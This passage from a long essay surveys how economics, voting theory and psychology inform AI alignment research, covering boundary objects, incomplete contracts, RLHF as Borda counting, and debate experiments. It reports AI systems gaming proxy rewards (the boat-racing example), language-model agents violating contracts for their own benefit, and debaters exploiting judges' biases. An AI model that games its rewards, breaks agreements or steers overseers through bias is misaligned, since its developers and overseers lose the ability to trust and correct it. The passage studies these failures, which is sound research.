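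Star found a sad example in the records of nineteenth-century brain research. Doctors gave the families of epileptic patients printed forms for recording the times and symptoms of seizures. The families, who were all poor, filled them in carefully and added notes in the margins, such as that the patient had eaten too much hot soup or ridden alone in a carriage. The doctors treated these notes as unimportant. Hot soup may well have been irrelevant, but the form had no place for causes the doctors hadn't thought of.

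At the museum, collectors who wanted money or scientific recognition had to follow Grinnell's rules, which suited his own research. But he needed Alexander's approval for expeditions, and he would have lost the amateurs if he had spoiled their trips. Star and Griesemer thought a procedure was sure to fail if one group imposed it on the rest. This is too optimistic as a general rule, because an employer can make people fill in a bad form for years, but it is more plausible for a museum that depended on volunteers.

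It's harder to know what the volunteers thought, because the university kept the director's and the patron's papers together in its archives, while the amateurs' records were scattered. Lee (2007), in *Boundary Negotiating Artifacts*, suspects that this gap in the records is partly why boundary objects seem to pass so smoothly from one group to another.

Charlotte Lee also objects to calling everything that passes between groups a boundary object. She discusses a study of a company that made semiconductor manufacturing equipment, where the engineers understood their own drawings but the assemblers found them too abstract. The two groups had to talk the drawings through, or look at something tangible, before the assemblers knew what to build. Lee concludes that such drawings are not boundary objects, because they did not give both groups the information they needed.

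Lee followed a newly formed team from several disciplines for a year as it designed a museum exhibition without standard procedures. She argues that such teams use sketches, drafts and other materials, which she calls "boundary negotiating artifacts", to establish procedures and sometimes to disrupt them. A biologist and an engineer who have just started working together should therefore expect to argue over several drafts before they have a form that both can use.

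*Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) applies Lee's idea to AI regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops or tests an AI system under a regulator's supervision. The European Union's AI Act requires member states to set up these sandboxes. The company may not know which tests the law requires, and the regulator may not know how to interpret the results. For example, 99% accuracy may be good enough for a security camera that raises an alert, but a self-driving car that detects 99% of pedestrians would miss 100 out of 10,000.

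Landa-Oregi and colleagues built a tool with a catalogue of tests, a shared dashboard for discussing the results, and automatic reports. When they first described the idea to ten people at a technology conference, only the technical people really understood it. They then showed a prototype to about 100 people at two later events, and heard that it was still too technical and that many companies would need only simple checks. So they added a form for describing the system and checklists for lower-risk systems.

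This is a good example of people changing an artefact as they learn what other groups need, but it is much weaker evidence that the tool works. The reactions came from demonstrations and informal discussions, and Landa-Oregi and colleagues left a proper evaluation for later. People can like a dashboard without making better decisions with it. Researchers could test whether the tool improves decisions by giving regulators the same test results with and without it, and comparing how often they notice a serious problem.

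### The word "alignment"

People in different fields interpret "alignment" differently. An engineer may call a system aligned if it does what its developer intended, while a philosopher may also ask whether the developer's intentions were good.

The word "alignment" fits Star's other conditions much less well. The engineer and the philosopher can both publish on alignment for years without needing anything from each other. Each may have a precise definition, but no shared task makes them compare the two. The people who use the word are also spread across companies, universities and governments, a much larger scale than Star had in mind. In most of its uses, then, "alignment" is more like the flag than Grinnell's specimens.

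A shared name still helps people find one another's papers and conferences. The name "cybernetics" did this, but it was not enough to keep its users together when their work had little in common.

Inside a single company, a written description of how an AI system should behave would be a better candidate for a boundary object than the word "alignment". Suppose lawyers and policy staff draft the document, raters use it to judge the system's answers, and engineers use the ratings to train the system. When the raters find a case that the document doesn't cover, they send it back to the drafters. Each group needs the document for different work, and their work changes the version they share.

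### The shared benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring method that researchers use to compare AI systems. It combines two of Star and Griesemer's types of boundary object, because the tasks form a repository and the scoring works like a standardised form.

Suppose a benchmark for honesty has 200 questions, and a system answers 180 of them honestly. An engineer sees a score of 90%, up from 85% for the previous version. A psychologist sorts the questions and finds the system answered all 100 of the plain factual ones honestly, but only 80 of the 100 in which a user pressed it to agree with something false. A regulator looks only at the ten medical questions and finds the system answered five honestly. All three are using the same benchmark, and none has made a mistake. Whether the questions measure honesty is a separate problem, which psychologists call construct validity.

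These uses meet Star's first condition. Whether the benchmark meets the other two depends on how people build and maintain it. If engineers write the questions alone and the psychologist only cites the score, the benchmark is not a product of shared work, but it comes much closer to what Star described if the psychologist's finding leads the psychologist and the engineers to write better questions about pressure from users.

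Even a true boundary object would not make the scores comparable. Researchers need something like Grinnell's collecting rules for that. Suppose a system has a 60% chance of solving each task in a benchmark, and its attempts are independent. One laboratory allows a single attempt per task and reports about 60%. Another allows five attempts and counts the task as solved if any succeeds. The chance that all five fail is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so the second laboratory reports about 99% for the same system. Both scores are correct, but anyone who compares them without knowing the number of attempts will think the second laboratory has a far better system.

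A useful label for a score would therefore give the exact version of the system, the wording of the instructions, the number of attempts, and who or what marked the answers. It should also report every run, not just the best, much as Grinnell wanted collectors to turn in everything they found. With rules like these, an economist or biologist could contribute a test without first becoming a machine learning researcher, and others could repeat it.

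Rules also have a drawback, which Star described as part of a cycle. Administrators or regulators tend to standardise a successful boundary object, and the things that don't fit end up in categories such as "none of the above". The people left in those categories may then start cooperating around something new. In a benchmark, the leftovers might be refusals, or answers that begin "it depends". A developer who marks them all as wrong gets a clear score, but loses the same kind of information that the doctors lost by ignoring the notes in the margins. It would be better to keep those answers and show them to a psychologist or a lawyer, who may notice a problem that nobody thought to include in the scoring.

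## What economists bring to alignment: contracts, incentives and voting

A scoring rule for an AI system, like a contract between two people, always leaves some cases out. Economists have studied these gaps in contracts for decades, and alignment researchers have borrowed their models. They have also borrowed social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision.

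### Contracts with gaps

In a principal-agent problem, a principal relies on an agent who has different aims and whose work the principal can't fully observe. The agent may slack or cut corners, which economists call moral hazard. In theory, the principal could prevent this with a contract that specifies the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance.

Nobody can write a contract that covers every contingency. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It has no term for a hurricane that destroys the crop, or for rotten peas. People leave things out of contracts because they didn't think of them, because drafting is expensive, or because no court could verify what happened. They also leave some gaps on purpose, to settle once they know more.

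Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, who works in law and economics, argued that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts. A reward function is the set of rules that gives an AI system points for what it does. OpenAI once trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it with the game's own points. The boat circled around targets that earned points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought designers should expect such mistakes and plan for them, as people who draft contracts do.

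Some gaps exist because one part of a job is easier to measure than another. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when pay depends on the measurable part, agents move their effort away from the rest. A school that pays teachers for test scores gets more test preparation and less creative problem-solving. The school may do better to pay a fixed salary, even though scores are easy to measure. Similarly, the designer of a self-driving car may need to reward speed less than seems ideal, because courtesy to other drivers is much harder to reward.

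### When the score leaves out half of what matters

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell turned this idea into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives an AI system a proxy, a score based on only some of those attributes. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with high diversity and well-being.

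| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the designer is better off, because the system is improving two neglected attributes. But nothing in the proxy makes the system stop at 5. As long as any diversity or well-being remains, it can trade some away for a little more revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level.

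They also proved a stronger result. Under a condition they call compactness, optimizing any fixed proxy that omits something will eventually lower the person's well-being below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the result depends heavily on this proviso. If the recommendation system had started with all four attributes at 2, the true value would have risen from 8 to 14.1, and the designer would have gained. Compactness also excludes any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can clearly do harm in such cases.

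Neth proposes a simpler condition. Optimising the proxy must eventually do harm if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every possible world with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. The recommendation system meets this condition if it starts with all four attributes at 5, a total of 20, because the best total without any diversity is 17.3. The condition is not necessary for harm, since the system in the table started at 16, too low to meet it, and still ended up worse.

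Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy is to keep changing the proxy as the system works. Neth objects that this requires the designer to measure every attribute and how much each matters, and a designer who could do that wouldn't need a proxy. According to NeurIPS's 2020 review summary of *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, the reviewers' concerns included whether the results apply to current real-world settings. Neth cites some evidence that they do: Gao and colleagues trained systems against a learned reward model and saw a similar rise and fall.

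Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, try to predict which qualities a system will neglect. An employer usually can't tell exactly how a bonus scheme weighs each part of a job, but a developer can calculate how strongly a reward model responds to each quality of an answer. They define a distortion index for each quality:

*D* = *λ*(*r*/*w*) + (1 − *λ*)

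Here *w* is how much the developer values the quality, *r* is how much weight the reward model gives it, and *λ*, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the score drives the system's behaviour. If the reward model gives a quality no weight, *r* is zero and the index is at its lowest, so the system neglects that quality most.

Wang and Huang also claim that a system puts more than the ideal effort into any quality with an index above 1, which is wrong as stated. Suppose a developer values three qualities equally, and their indexes are 1.1, 1.8 and 0.1. If each quality improves with the square root of the effort spent on it, the system divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the indexes, giving the qualities 27%, 73% and less than 1%. The first quality gets less than its ideal third even though its index is above 1. Critics can find and fix an error like this because the claim is precise.

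Their other main result concerns AI agents that use tools. If every tool and every pair of tools adds one quality to check, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 100 tools give 5,050. A developer who can run only one check per tool covers 18% of the qualities with 10 tools and 2% with 100. This is a useful warning, but the calculation gives every pair equal weight, and a single test of the finished work may catch many bad combinations at once.

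### What carries over from employees to trained systems

Most of these models assume things about the agent that are true of employees. Some of them also hold for AI systems.

| Assumption about a human agent | Does it hold for a trained AI system? |
|---|---|
| The principal can't specify everything he or she wants | Yes |
| Effort on one task leaves less for others | Mostly, because computation is limited |
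| The agent has goals before the job begins | No, training shapes them |
| The agent works for pay and would rather do less | Not in any obvious sense |
| The agent can refuse the contract or bargain over it | Not usually |
| Courts and social norms fill the gaps | Only if the system has learned to respect them |

The most important assumption in a principal-agent model is that the agent's goals are fixed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe mechanics who mislead customers because the garage pays them for completed repairs. If the garage switches to a salary, the mechanics lose that reason to lie. But training with a reward changes what an AI system tends to do, so a system trained on the same measure might keep recommending needless repairs after the reward is removed. While the principal in such a model chooses what to pay, an AI developer also has to consider what goals a reward will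 produce.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield noticed this difference. They wrote that a designer and an AI system share a goal in principle, because the designer sets it, but any gap between the reward and what people want puts the two in conflict. More recent papers describe other sources of conflict. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) argues that a system inherits goals, some of them contradictory, from several sources, and *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that conflicts can arise during training. Moral hazard can therefore occur without laziness, but not all of economists' usual remedies apply to AI systems. One remedy is to sell the firm to the agent, who then keeps the profits and so has reason to work well. For an AI system, this would mean giving it people's true values, which is the problem researchers were already trying to solve.

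Fixed salaries don't transfer directly either, because a system learns nothing from a reward that never varies, whereas most teachers will teach without a bonus. The nearest equivalent is to optimise the reward less strongly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard way to do this, in which the developer penalises a language model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

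### Filling the gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's most original suggestion came from law. Suppose someone hires a mover to carry boxes across a room, and a vase is in the way. The contract has no term about vases, but the mover walks around it, because anyone who broke it would have to pay for it, get a bad reputation or at least feel guilty. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. They conjectured that alignment will require systems that can use a community's norms to work out implied terms, such as not breaking the vase. A fixed rule against breaking things would not be enough, because breaking the vase might be justified if the boxes contained medical equipment that someone urgently needed.

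Language models are now good at part of this task. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, hid a negotiated term from each of several real contracts, described a situation where it would matter, and asked readers to predict it. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. Experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time and language models 88%. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. That is a problem for alignment, because a system most needs to understand people when they want something unusual. The test also used only terms the parties had thought of, so it doesn't show how well models fill the worst gaps, which nobody has thought of.

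A system can understand an agreement and still break it. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents negotiated contracts and then acted under them. They left out useful contingencies, got less value from their contracts than a simple fixed strategy did, and violated the agreements when doing so benefited them. Economists study how agreements are enforced as well as how they are worded, so these results would not surprise them.

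### How a reward model turns disagreement into a score

Contract theory mostly concerns one principal, but a reward model usually learns from many people's choices, in what researchers call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If *a* and *b* are the rewards of answers A and B, the usual formula, called the Bradley-Terry model, predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*))

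The probability of choosing A is 50% when the two rewards are equal and 80% when A's reward is 1.39 higher. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Suppose 51 people rank three answers A, B, C, and 49 rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival by 51 to 49, and everyone prefers B to C. No set of rewards can reproduce all of these preferences, because B's reward would have to be far higher than C's while A's was almost equal to both. The best compromise gives A a reward of 0, B 0.71 and C −0.80.

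| Comparison | People who prefer the first answer | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 51% | 33% |
| A or C | 51% | 69% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts the wrong win rate for every pair, but the right average for each answer. A wins 51% of its comparisons, B 74.5% and C 24.5%, and the predictions have the same averages. The best fit always matches these averages when people compare every pair equally often. A higher reward means a higher average, so the rewards must rank the answers by how often they win.

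A Borda count produces this same order. The method, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century, gives each candidate points according to its place on each ballot. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, A gets 102, B gets 149 and C gets 49, so B wins. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that RLHF's reward models rank answers this way in general, given unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and the freedom to give each answer any reward.

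B's victory is defensible, since everyone ranks B first or second, while 49 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, though critics complain that it rewards blandness. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) treats a similar case, in which red beats the majority's favourite colour, as counterintuitive. People can reasonably disagree about which answer should win, but a developer who thinks of the reward model as a neutral estimate may not notice that there is a choice.

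### What voting theorists have proved

The role of C is harder to defend. Nobody prefers it to B, so it has no chance of winning. Yet without C, A would beat B by 51 to 49. C might just be a clumsier wording of B, and language models produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that gives near-duplicates less weight. The method's guarantee wouldn't help here, because it assumes that people split almost evenly between answers that are almost the same, and everyone notices that C is worse than B.

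People can also gain by lying. If A's 51 supporters pretend to rank B last, the scores become 102 for A, 98 for B and 100 for C, and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have this kind of incentive. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove the incentive, such as following the preferences of one randomly chosen person. A contractor paid by the hour may not care enough about the result to lie, but a political group in a public consultation might.

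A third difficulty is that choices don't show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Suppose 80% of users slightly dislike reading about a grant for poor students and lose 1 unit each, while the other 20% gain 10 units each. Including the grant benefits users by 1.2 units on average, but 80% of the choices are against it, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that omit it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only such choices can always recover the average benefit.

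Real reward models also can't set each answer's score separately, because they calculate scores from features of the answers so that they can score answers nobody has rated. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest version, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features, and tested it against two axioms. Under Pareto optimality, if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer must rank higher. Under pairwise majority consistency, if some possible ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the method must choose that ranking.

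Bradley-Terry fitting with a weighted sum can violate both axioms. This is surprising for Pareto optimality, which every standard voting rule satisfies in ordinary elections. The violation happens because the same weights have to fit every comparison. Everyone may agree that one answer is slightly better than another, but the weights that put this pair in the right order may fit many other pairs worse. Ge and colleagues designed a different rule that satisfies both axioms. They also proved that any rule restricted to weighted sums must violate Pareto optimality if it uses only the majority's preference on each pair.

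These proofs show that failures are possible, but not that they are common. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely all agree. Most reward models are also more flexible than a weighted sum, although their paper reports that later work extended the result to richer models.

### Newer methods and actual practice

Researchers have since looked for better rules. *Differential Voting* (2026) shows that different training formulas correspond to different classical voting rules, so a developer can choose a voting rule deliberately. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives an algorithm that violated the two axioms less often than Bradley-Terry fitting on artificial and real preference data. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats answers as closer together or further apart, while most earlier work treated them as unrelated candidates.

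Nash learning, another approach, doesn't use a reward. It trains a system to produce answers that people would prefer, at least half the time, to those of any rival system. In the example it always gives A. If three equal groups rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, and Nash learning gives each answer a third of the time. A single reward can't represent such a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that there must be a cycle whenever no answer beats all the others. But when 55% of people prefer one of two answers, Nash learning still gives that answer to everyone.

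In one of the more practical tests, Siththaranjan and colleagues measured how often a reward model scored a harmful answer to a trick prompt above a safe one. They used a dataset in which some choices were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. The rate was 52% for a model trained on the helpfulness choices, 4% for one trained on the harmlessness choices, and 25% for one trained on both. They then estimated a range of scores for each answer and used the pessimistic end. This cut the rate to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The test covered reward models, not finished chatbots, but it showed that combining different judgements carelessly can make a reward model favour harmful answers measurably more often.

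There is much less evidence that developers have changed their practice. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems take the majority's choice on each pair of answers and discard the size of the majority before fitting the reward model. This produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat. In the example, this rule picks A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also reports a 2025 proof that RLHF respects majorities if only one person labels each comparison, because the data then contain no split votes. So the well-known Borda result may not describe many of the systems people use.

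Developers who take majority votes seem to do so to remove noise, not because they prefer Copeland's rule to Borda's. The survey names no company that changed its training to satisfy an axiom, but companies publish little about how they combine ratings, so some may have made such a change without disclosing it.

### Ratings may be neither votes nor preferences

Calling a rating a vote may be a mistake. Voters choose on behalf of themselves and their community, but a company hires annotators and often gives them instructions. When annotators judge which of two answers has the correct dosage of a drug, there is a correct answer, and disagreement is mostly error. Ge and colleagues accept that statistical estimation suits such cases, but argue that people can also disagree legitimately because they have different values. Most sets of ratings probably contain both kinds of disagreement, and the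 percentages alone don't distinguish them.

A reward model differs from an election even when the ratings it is trained on resemble votes. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) finds that some voting axioms carry over with new definitions, while others, such as the rule that a majority's first choice must win, have no clear equivalent. A reward model also has to score answers that no one has rated, which is like guessing how people would have voted on candidates they never saw.

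The other objection is that quick choices may not reflect stable preferences. The same person might choose differently when tired, or if the answers were shown in the opposite order. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat such influences as hidden context, meaning anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. They proved that if these influences are random and affect every answer alike, the reward model will still rank answers by their average value to people. This result is a good reply to the worry about random noise, but it doesn't help with shared biases. If nearly everyone overrates confident answers, the reward model will learn to score those answers too highly.

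This objection doesn't affect the Borda theorem, which describes what training does with the recorded choices, whatever those choices mean. It applies with more force to the axioms, because overriding a unanimous choice is a serious fault when people prefer what they chose, but much less serious when they chose it by mistake.

Preferences may also be the wrong target for alignment. We don't want an accountant to do whatever clients prefer, and we judge accountants partly by the standards of their profession. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's mover likewise avoids the vase because of norms that neither party wrote down. But communities disagree about norms too and would still need a fair way to settle those disagreements, so social choice theory remains relevant.

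### Why voting theory travelled better

The three checks on a borrowed idea, drawn from the history of information theory in psychology, help compare the two imports. The claim that alignment is a principal-agent problem is a useful analogy, but it isn't specific enough to be shown wrong. Its formal versions can be shown wrong, and critics have found real weaknesses in them. The main weakness is in their assumptions, which don't adequately explain how training forms goals. Few people have tested their predictions on working systems. The framework has nevertheless spread widely. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) lists several alignment methods that build on it, though *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) called the specific lessons of incomplete contracts for language models underexplored.

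Social choice theory easily passes the first check, because anyone can calculate a Borda count and compare it with a reward model's ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues did this with artificial data and found that the two agreed closely. Researchers also know many of the conditions under which this agreement fails, such as when labels are decided by majority vote. The third check is only half complete. Researchers have tested whether new rules satisfy the axioms, but not the more important question of whether people who disagree would find the resulting systems fairer.

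Voting theory probably did better because both fields could prove things about the same object. An economist can read a table showing that 51% of people prefer A to B as election results, a machine learning researcher can read it as training data, and either can check a proof about it without accepting the other's view. The table is a very precise boundary object. "Reward" is less precise because it can mean a worker's pay or a signal that changes a system's goals, and a proof about one may not hold for the other.

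The mathematics had existed for years. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments, and the Borda result to a 2009 article in a social choice journal. Alignment research has also contributed to economics. Ge and colleagues introduced a new subject to voting theory, which they call linear social choice, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains their result to economists.

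Precision may be only part of the explanation, because some of these researchers already worked in both fields. Ariel Procaccia, who co-wrote both the axioms paper and the survey, had co-edited a handbook of computational social choice in 2016. A field with fewer such people might have taken much longer to use an equally precise connection.

The table of percentages is easy to share partly because it omits so much, including how long the annotators thought, whether they understood the question, and whether they would give the same answer next week. Voting theorists can't recover this information from the percentages.

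## What psychologists bring to alignment: experiments, measurement and a risky vocabulary

Psychologists use experiments to find out how people reach their choices, which a table of annotators' percentages doesn't show. Alignment researchers have borrowed these methods to test people and, more recently, AI systems. They have also borrowed many psychological terms, though less carefully.

### Testing the judges

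The best-known request for this kind of help is *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, by Irving and Askell (2019), who were researchers at OpenAI. They pointed out that many alignment plans depend on people answering questions about what is true or good. If people answer badly, a system trained on their answers will learn the mistakes, however good the machine learning is. Developers therefore need to know how well people answer, and Irving and Askell thought most AI safety researchers lacked the training to find out.

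Their main example was debate, a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems, each trained to win, argue for different answers to a question, and a person reads the exchange and picks the winner. Suppose one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller may not have thought of either point, but can check both. The hope is that lying will lose, because the opponent will expose it.

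This depends on the judge. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would amplify the judge's existing tendencies, good or bad. Honest debaters will do well if the judge drops a bias once someone points it out, but if the judge welcomes any evidence that supports the bias, debaters will learn to supply it. Only experiments could show which kind of judge most people are. AI systems in 2019 couldn't debate in ordinary language, so they proposed that people play the debaters.

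Their informal trials showed how easily such an experiment can mislead. In one, two people argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and the judge could check only one pixel. The honest debater usually won. But a judge could also have caught the liar by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. People find it hard to invent details quickly, but an AI system might do it easily, so we would learn little about AI debaters from catching human liars this way. In another trial, about theoretical computer science, the judge misunderstood the question without the honest debater noticing, and believed the liar.

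### How the judges did

Early results on debate were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people one argument for a right answer and one for a wrong answer, each with evidence from the text. The arguments didn't make people more accurate. The same group reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) that adding counter-arguments didn't help either.

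In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success by hiding the text from judges, who had to rely on what the debaters told them. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and is wrong half the time. When people played the debaters and advisers, judges did better with debate. But hiding the text suits debate unusually well, because one debater can quote a line that refutes the other's argument.

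In a later study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19, a subject on which the judges already had opinions. Debate raised accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. Debate's advantage was larger among people with mainstream beliefs about the disease (15.2%) than among sceptics (4.7%), although sceptics presumably had more mistaken beliefs to correct.

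In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single adviser, and then chose again.

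| What the judges did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then judged a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it in a group | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate, then took a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, then voted with more weight for confident judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

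The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant, but it probably overstates how much debate helped. Guessing would score 50%, so more than half of the rise only brought the judges up to that level. Their low starting score was probably due partly to chance, since the judges who questioned an adviser began near 50%. After the sessions, the debate group scored 9 points higher than the adviser group, but with about a hundred people in each condition, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

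Voting did best, although Carro and colleagues calculated those figures by regrouping judges from the other conditions rather than running a new experiment. Voting helps most when judges make different mistakes. If three judges err independently and are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 65% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 35% of the time. Voting changes nothing if all the judges fall for the same trick. In a talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, warns that AI debaters could steer an argument towards a blind spot that the whole jury shares.

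*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) looked for such blind spots. In the study, 369 people each judged a written debate about a detective story, in which one AI system accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had an AI system rewrite one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for instance by adding jargon, logical fallacies or extra length. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right. Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but too few people saw each one to establish that it worked. The researchers also used only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

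They report a larger effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the experiment used only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in the same two, which may simply have been easier to solve.

A judge who already knows the AI system's answer can also be biased towards it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told people that a model was right most of the time but not always. In their first study, half of the 192 participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

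Recchia and colleagues also found a more mundane explanation for an earlier result that seemed to show people can catch a model's mistakes. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and his colleagues had reported that people working with a language model beat both unassisted people and the model on difficult questions. This could happen without the person catching any errors through conversation. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and accepts the model's answers to the rest, and the model is right on 75% of those. The pair then scores 82.5%. In the original data, people who talked to the model for longer were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. The pair's advantage over the model will shrink as models improve, because people will know fewer answers that the model doesn't.

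Using AI judges instead of people doesn't solve these problems. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but cut the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. A jury made up of copies of one model is little better than a single judge, because the copies tend to make the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 or higher between the errors of copies of the same small model.

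### What a score measures

The researchers in these experiments knew the right answers, so their accuracy figures are easy to interpret. Many AI evaluations are supposed to measure something more general, such as reasoning or honesty, and it is harder to tell whether they do. Psychologists have the same difficulty with intelligence tests. They use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

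Suppose a benchmark has 100 mathematics problems meant to test whether an AI system can analyse equations. One problem asks for the number that satisfies *x*³ = *x* + 1, and its writer expects the solver to derive a formula. A system with a calculator can skip the derivation and use bisection, which repeatedly halves the range that contains the answer. At *x* = 1 the left side is smaller than the right, and at *x* = 2 it is larger, so the answer lies between 1 and 2. At 1.5 the left side is still larger, so the answer lies between 1 and 1.5. Twenty halvings give the answer, about 1.3247, to within a millionth.

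If the system solves 80 of the problems, 30 of them by bisection, then 80% is a valid measure of how often it finds the right number, but not of analysis, because at most 50 of the answers involved any. An engineer who only needs numbers can rely on the score, but a mathematician who wants help with a proof can't, because a proof has no number to search for.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes an audit of such shortcuts on science benchmarks, in which three AI models examined the same 300 solutions. Gemini flagged 26.4% of them and Claude flagged 25.8%, largely the same ones, but GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4%. Checking for mistaken steps is a poor substitute for this kind of audit, because a solution can use a shortcut such as bisection without making any mistakes.

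The disagreement between auditors raises the separate problem of reliability, which is whether a measurement stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. Another example comes from *When the Judge Changes*, where the weakest AI judge reversed 32% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and the strongest ones still reversed 12–15%. Fixing this would not establish construct validity, since a judge can consistently reward the wrong thing.

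Alignment itself is even harder to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that nobody can measure it directly, so researchers use proxies, such as honesty tests and "model organisms" (AI systems that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it). Human ratings are another proxy. In their conference workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues ask what human feedback measures, given that irrelevant alternatives can change people's preferences and an arbitrary first number can skew their estimates. They say cognitive science has so far played a limited role in shaping the leading AI systems, even though the psychologists who dominate that field have studied these distortions for decades.

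### Chimps and scheming

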